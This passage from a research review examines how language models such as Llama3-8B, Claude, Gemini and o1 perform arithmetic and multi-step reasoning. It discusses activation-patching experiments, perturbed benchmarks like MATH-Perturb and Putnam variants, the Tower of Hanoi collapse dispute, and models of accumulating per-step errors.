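Even with the right operation, a model can fail because the operands do not reach the last token properly. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, asked how little movement of information Llama3-8B needs for sums such as $A + B + C$. They restricted the model in three stages:

1. In the first 15 layers, they prevented tokens from exchanging information about the particular numbers. They replaced each token's activation with its average over prompts that had the same token in that place but different numbers elsewhere.
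2. In the next two layers, they let only the last token read from the others.
3. In the remaining 15 layers, they cut off the last token from everything except itself and the marker at the start of the text.

The restricted model still solved 99.5 per cent of the three-number sums that the full model had solved. It needed only five of the 64 attention heads in the two reading layers to stay above 95 per cent, and three of those heads read one operand each. The last token therefore doesn't need a partial result such as $A + B$ from an earlier token.

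The same restricted model gave very different results when the wording changed. The table shows its accuracy on the prompts that the full model had answered correctly.

| Format | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| "The sum of $A$ and $B$ is" and its counterpart for differences | 100% | 100% |
| A question with the same content | 100% | 100% |
| A story about cookies | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| A short Python program | 0.1% | 2.0% |

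The full model scored over 99 per cent in all four formats. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that the model needs additional components to understand stories and programs. The design suggests a more specific explanation, that the restriction stops the model from copying numbers to other tokens and reading them from there. If the averages came from prompts with the same wording, as in the original task, they would preserve the story's content and erase only the traces of the numbers at other tokens. In a program that sets `a` to 36 and later prints `a + b`, the model may copy 36 to the second `a` in an early layer and read it from there. In a story, it may move the number of cookies to the word "cookies".

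The failure might also come from the timing, since the researchers chose the two reading layers for plain sums. They could check this by searching for the best layers separately for stories and programs. Either way, the table covers the restricted model's failures on problems that the full model solves. It shows that the formats depend on different early processing, but not that errors in this processing cause the full model's failures.

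This weakens Naganna and colleagues' contrast between activation states and distinct circuits. They found shared neurons in the late layers but did not intervene on the attention heads or earlier layers, where Mamidanna and colleagues found the difference. Two formats can use separate circuits to gather the operands and the same neurons to write the answer. A fault in one of those circuits would then leave the shared neurons in the wrong state, and copying their activations would hide the cause.

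Some failures on problems written in symbols may have a simpler cause. In Mamidanna and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B solved 95.6 per cent of subtractions with three numbers but only 51.8 per cent of those with two. The longer problems require subtracting twice, so the failures on the shorter ones are more likely to come from the prompt's layout than from an inability to subtract. The model may, for example, have predicted a space or another symbol instead of a number. Researchers should therefore check whether the wrong answers are numbers before patching anything.

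### Patches that would locate the fault

The three studies locate the failure in different places. Naganna and colleagues place it in the state of the late neurons. Cheng and colleagues place it mostly in the calculation for long problems, though their one-step results don't rule out errors in choosing the operation. Mamidanna and colleagues' results suggest looking at how the operands move through the model. A sequence of patches could distinguish these explanations, as long as no donor contains the target's answer.

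Suppose Llama3-8B fails on a story in which seven boxes hold 13 pencils each.

| What to copy into the failed run | Donor that the model solves | What a repair would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The last token's residual stream after layer 14 | A story about $x \times y$, without numbers | The failed run had not identified the operation |
| The output of the heads in layers 15 and 16 that read the operands | A story about 7 + 13 | The operands had not arrived properly |
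| Both of the above | The same two stories | Both inputs were faulty |

If none of these patches worked, although each had worked on other problems, the fault would most likely lie in the calculation itself. For the second patch, copying the output of individual heads is safer than copying the whole residual stream, which would also bring in the donor's operation. Researchers should record every new answer, because an answer of 20 would show that the patch had carried over the addition.

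The reverse patch copies activations from the failed run into a successful one. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), this shows which activations the behaviour needs, while copying from a successful run into a failed one shows which are sufficient to restore it. If copying the failed run's operand-head activations makes a successful run fail, those heads are probably carrying bad information. Copying the failed run's late-neuron activations would prove little, since they may simply bring over the wrong answer.

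Patching the whole residual stream between code and another format is risky. Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, patched the last token between formats in five models and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, 68 per cent did when they patched prose into mathematical notation, but only 16 per cent did when they patched prose into code. A patch between code and another format may therefore fail to repair an answer only because the activations are incompatible. Patching between two successful runs first would reveal this.

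In *Lost in Reordering*, Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026) have already patched failed runs at an earlier point. They changed the word order of GSM8K questions in Hindi and Malayalam, which both have fairly free word order. This lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy in Hindi from 76.3 to 61.8 per cent when the model wrote out its reasoning without being given examples. For 65 Hindi and 67 Malayalam questions that the model had solved only in the original order, they copied activations at the question's tokens from the successful run into the failed one.

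Patches worked best between layers 5 and 25, most often at tokens that link a quantity to the thing it counts. This fits the paper's error analysis, which found that the model's most common mistake was attaching a number to the wrong thing. These patches act on the question, and the model still has to write its solution, so they are less likely than patches at the last token to insert a finished answer.

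The result is preliminary. The repair rates for different kinds of words aren't adjusted for how many tokens each patch replaced, and the researchers report no comparison with random tokens. Any disturbance might turn some wrong solutions into right ones, particularly when a model writes many steps and one different token can change the rest.

Researchers can also look for a fault without a donor run. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) studies models that answer questions about images and text, and raises their accuracy by copying the later representations of an image back into earlier layers. The gain was usually larger than from doing the same with text, so extra computation alone doesn't explain it. Copying back the later representations of the number tokens in a failed word problem would test whether the operands become usable too late. The patch would contain only what the failed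 run had computed, so a repair could not come from another run's answer.

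## Models that write out their reasoning

The patching experiments on word problems required the model to answer in a single token, so they don't establish how a model solves a problem in written steps. It may use heuristics within each step while the sequence of steps follows an algorithm.

A model that adds two 20-digit numbers column by column may get 7 + 8 + 1 = 16 from a memorised table or from overlapping rules. If it writes the 6, carries the 1 and moves to the next column, the whole calculation is still column addition.

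The method used inside each step does affect how often the model slips. If every step is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $T$ steps are right with probability $p^T$:

| Accuracy per step | 20 steps | 255 steps | 1,023 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 97% | 90% |

A model can therefore go from failing nearly all long problems to solving most of them without changing its procedure. The formula assumes that the model never corrects a mistake, so a model that checks its work can do better than the formula predicts.

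### School problems in 2026

In March 2026, an informal rerun of GSM-Symbolic tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 questions, ten from each of the 100 templates. It focused on the irrelevant clauses that had lowered every model's accuracy in the original study.

Apple had not released those questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses, 945 of them usable. With these, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause might reasonably change the answer, and judged that only 117 would not. On those 117 questions, accuracy fell by at most 2 points, and none of the falls was statistically distinguishable from zero.

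One clause that passed describes a discount on purchases of 50 or more anchors, in a question about a smaller purchase. One that failed says that three of a player's baskets were "later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which would change his score. This supports the objection that many of the original errors came from reasonable readings of unclear questions.

A language model filtered the questions, so it may have kept the clauses that language models find easy to dismiss. GPT-5.5 kept 12 per cent of the clauses, while Claude Opus, as a second judge, kept 36 per cent. The two agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The falls were close to zero with either judge's selection, but 117 questions are too few to rule out a true fall of 3 or 4 points. Human judges would make the test more independent.

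### Edits that break the method

New numbers and irrelevant clauses leave the method of solution unchanged, so a model that had memorised a method for every type of school problem could still pass tests that make only these changes. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on problems where the original method no longer works. Mathematically trained PhD students edited each of 279 of the hardest problems from the MATH benchmark in two ways, both of which changed the answer. One edit kept the original method usable, while the other changed about as little text but made the method fail.

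| Model | Original | Method still works | Method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The clearest case of memorisation is MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics. It solved 32.3 per cent of the original problems from MATH's training set but only 5.2 per cent of those from the test set. After edits that kept the solution method the same, its score on the training problems fell to 7.3 per cent. o1-mini scored almost the same on original problems from both sets, and the edits that preserved the method did not lower its score.

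The falls in the last column are harder to interpret because the students were told to make these problems require deeper mathematics, so even a model with no memorised methods would do worse on them. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 wrong solutions to problems that the model had solved in an easier version. They attributed about 40 per cent of o1-mini's errors and 25 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, such as applying the old method where it no longer worked. With samples this small, the true shares could be very different.

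In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three are picked at random. The probability that the three are in consecutive seats is 1/12. The edited version picks the three in order and requires the first to sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second person must now sit in the middle, which is true of a third of the orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced this to the original condition and answered 1/12. In 20 further attempts it was right ten times, and about three of the ten errors were of this kind. The model could therefore solve the problem but sometimes started with the familiar solution instead, which shows that a heuristic can affect the choice of method as well as the steps that follow.

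These scores cover models up to early 2025 and don't show how often newer models make the same mistake.

### Competition problems with new names or a new setting

A more recent and harder set comes from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* covers all 1,051 problems from 1938 to 2024. It includes four kinds of renaming, as well as a rewrite of each problem that changes the setting and the answer but keeps the plan of the proof. The table shows the most disruptive kind of renaming, which uses strings such as "qzxwvtnp", next to the rewrites.

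| Model | Original | Meaningless names | Same plan, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 55.2% | 45.5% |
| o3 | 51.5% | 46.8% | 38.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | 21.4% | 13.8% |

A smaller test of a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, showed a similar pattern. Its accuracy fell from 58.8 to 47.1 per cent with meaningless names (85 problems) and from 56.6 to 32.9 per cent on the rewrites (76 problems). The test started with 100 problems, but each comparison includes only those with usable results for both versions.

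The researchers conclude that the models' main remaining weakness is transferring a plan to a new setting. But a new setting can also make the same plan harder to carry out. In their example, which asks for the best proportions of a buoy, the answer to the original problem is the ratio $2\sqrt5/5$, while the rewritten problem leads to a cubic equation.

They checked whether the rewrites were harder by having another model compare the difficulty of every pair without seeing any scores. It judged 487 rewrites harder than the original, 27 easier and 537 equally hard. On the equally hard pairs, average accuracy over 18 models fell by 3.4 points, from 21.5 to 18.1 per cent. Over all the problems, the published scores give an average fall of about 10 points, from about 28 per cent. Greater difficulty therefore probably explains much of the fall, though a small fall remains even on pairs the model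 judged equally hard.

The study also reports that, when the names changed, models failed about 34 per cent of the problems they had originally solved. Average accuracy fell by only about 2.4 points, however. Models had originally solved 28 per cent of the problems, so losing a third of those would lower accuracy by 9 to 10 points, and they must have gained about 7 points on problems they had originally missed. Most of the losses may therefore be ordinary variation between attempts. Testing models twice on the original problems would show how many solutions they lose when nothing has changed.

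### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Another way to test for a general procedure is to make the problem longer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), several of whom had also worked on GSM-Symbolic, did this with four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves $n$ disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves.

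"The Illusion of Thinking" tested models trained to write long reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time. The models' accuracy began to collapse at around seven or eight disks and fell to about zero with more. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. When the prompt contained the algorithm, accuracy collapsed at about the same number of disks.

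A collapse on its own is weak evidence that a model has no general procedure. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so with a constant accuracy $p$ per move, the share of solved puzzles $a_n$ changes as follows:

$$a_{n+1} = p\,a_n^2 \approx a_n^2$$

A model that was equally reliable on every move and solved 80 per cent of seven-disk puzzles would solve about 64 per cent with eight disks, 41 per cent with nine, 17 per cent with ten and 3 per cent with eleven. This decline would look like a sudden breakdown on a graph of accuracy against the number of disks.

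The positions of the errors show that this isn't the whole explanation. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. At that error rate, the model would fail about half of the five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got through more than 100 moves with ten. Its error rate per move must therefore depend on the puzzle's size, perhaps because larger puzzles have more disks to keep track of.

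In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he credits largely to Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) raised two main objections. The models may have stopped because the list of moves was too long to write out, and some of the other puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs, but the study counted those cases as failures.

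Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles from their revised paper, along with all Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. They defend the main result on the grounds that the models mostly failed River Crossing with three or more pairs, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves. Output limits can't explain the Hanoi collapse either, because 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks at Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move. He suggests that the models may have stopped before reaching the limit, but that would not explain wrong moves near the start of a list.

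Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked for a limited number of moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. This is good evidence against output length as the main cause of the failures, though the set-up also requires the model to continue from unfamiliar positions.

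In River Crossing, Gemini solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The large puzzle has an easy solution: two pairs cross, one pair returns, and this repeats until everyone is across. Nobody is separated from their agent, and 197 crossings are enough. A model can therefore write a long solution correctly when it consists of a simple loop. The smaller puzzles allow far fewer safe moves and require search.

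Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. The models can therefore state the algorithm, but they may have memorised such a well-known program. Writing out the moves tests whether a model can also carry out the algorithm. Accuracy collapsed even when the prompt included the algorithm, which suggests that the models of 2025 failed at carrying it out.

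### Small errors that build up

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) attribute the failures to small errors in attention rather than a collapse of reasoning. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first $c$ moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks labelled in random order so that a memorised list would not help. Accuracy fell as $c$ grew, even though the prompt specified which disk to move at every step.

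They first considered independent errors, but the formula $p^T$ fitted their data poorly. In their own model, an error has $q$ components, its typical size grows in proportion to the length $c$ of the task, and the answer is wrong once the error passes a threshold. For $q=2$, their formula simplifies to

$$a = 1-e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

where $r$ measures the amount of noise. If we set both formulas to 95 per cent accuracy at 50 steps, they give very different curves:

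| Length of the task | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 97% | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| Errors that build up ($q=2$) | over 99.9% | 95% | 53% | 17% |

With errors that build up, a model is almost perfect on short tasks and then fails quickly, while following the same procedure throughout.

The general formula fitted the results on nearly all of the eight tasks, including multiplication, binary addition and reversing a list. But a good fit to a smooth curve doesn't prove what causes the errors, and Raju and Netrapalli report that a version in which errors grow more slowly with length fits about as well. Neither version explains how a model performs a single step.

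The formula's one complete failure was with Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. The researchers suspected that the model was using different algorithms for different lengths. When they told it to split the numbers into digits and follow a fixed procedure, its results matched the formula. This supports their explanation, so the algorithm a model uses for addition may depend on the prompt and the numbers.

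*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that two frontier models still became unreliable on problems with many dependent steps when they could not run code. All the requests completed, so failed requests don't explain the errors. Letting the models run code largely fixed this, because the computer then carried out the exact steps.

### Likely answers in o1

A general procedure should work equally well whether or not its output is probable text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found that earlier language models did better when the correct output was probable text. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the 2023 tests on an early version of o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length.

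In one test, o1 had to decode messages written in a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. It decoded 92 per cent of the messages in the most probable group but only 47 per cent in the least probable, and it tended to write more reasoning for improbable messages. It did better on a shift of 13, which is common online, than on a shift of 12, which is rare, but only when the messages were less probable.

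This is a clear influence of the training text, but it doesn't rule out an algorithm. A person who decodes letter by letter may misread a letter and correct it because the word makes no sense. That habit helps with ordinary sentences but can introduce errors when the message really does contain an unlikely word. McCoy and colleagues suggest that probability could have an effect when o1 writes each token and when it chooses between possible lines of reasoning. Comparing o1's decoded letters before and after it settled on a word would help to separate these possibilities, but OpenAI did not show users o1's reasoning.

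### Why high accuracy does not reveal the method

The failures of 2024 and 2025 are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. By September 2026, frontier models scored so high on Tier 4, the hardest part of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, that it could no longer distinguish the best of them.

Very high accuracy shows that a model's steps are reliable or that it corrects its mistakes. Suppose a model solved 98 per cent of a set of problems that each took 200 steps. If it could not correct mistakes, each step would need to be about 99.99 per cent accurate. But the model could achieve such high accuracy with exact procedures, with a very large number of overlapping heuristics, or by combining memorised methods with a search that tries several and discards those that fail. These possibilities predict different errors, so when a model makes almost none, researchers need harder problems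 or interventions to distinguish them.

### Changing the written steps

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can intervene on the text without access to the model's activations. The Putnam study did this with problems that a model had solved in their original version but failed in a changed one. Four models received the changed problem either alone, with the opening of an expert's solution, or with the opening of their own earlier solution. Both openings stopped at the first equation and used the names from the changed problem.

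The expert's start helped on the renamed problems. The model succeeded only with it in 90 cases and only without it in 28. The researchers found no significant benefit on the rewrites with a new setting. They conclude that failures after a change of names are easier to repair than failures after a change of setting.

An expert's start may contain the key idea, so it can help a model whether or not the names caused the failure. Patching has the same problem when the copied activations already contain the answer. The model's own start is the fairer test because it adds no outside knowledge, and it didn't help significantly (p = 0.08). If the new names had only made the model start wrongly, restoring its original start should have fixed more of the failures. A longer extract might work better, since the first equation may come before the decisive step.

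Raju and Netrapalli told Gemini 2.5 Flash to write numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, so that 347 becomes $3x^2+4x+7$ and the powers of $x$ label each digit's place. With this prompt, Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. This suggests that many errors came from using the wrong digit, not from failing to multiply two digits. But the prompt also told Flash which steps to follow, so isolating the effect of the labels would require testing a prompt with the same steps and no labels.

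Researchers could test directly for an algorithm by replacing an intermediate value in the model's written reasoning, as interchange interventions do with activations. For 27 + 38, they would change the written carry from 1 to 0 and let the model continue. If the model uses the written carry, it should answer 55. An answer of 65 would mean either that it noticed the mistake or that it worked out the sum without using the written steps. The second possibility is plausible for small sums, because Claude 3.5 Haiku described a carry that its network did not appear to use.

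Longer sums would make the test clearer. The researcher should choose numbers that the model can't add without writing out steps, change one carry, and predict the whole answer. A model that follows column addition should get one digit wrong by 1, or several digits wrong if the changed carry affects later carries. The researcher should also make edits that leave the mathematics unchanged, such as rewording a step, to check that the answer changes only when the carry does.
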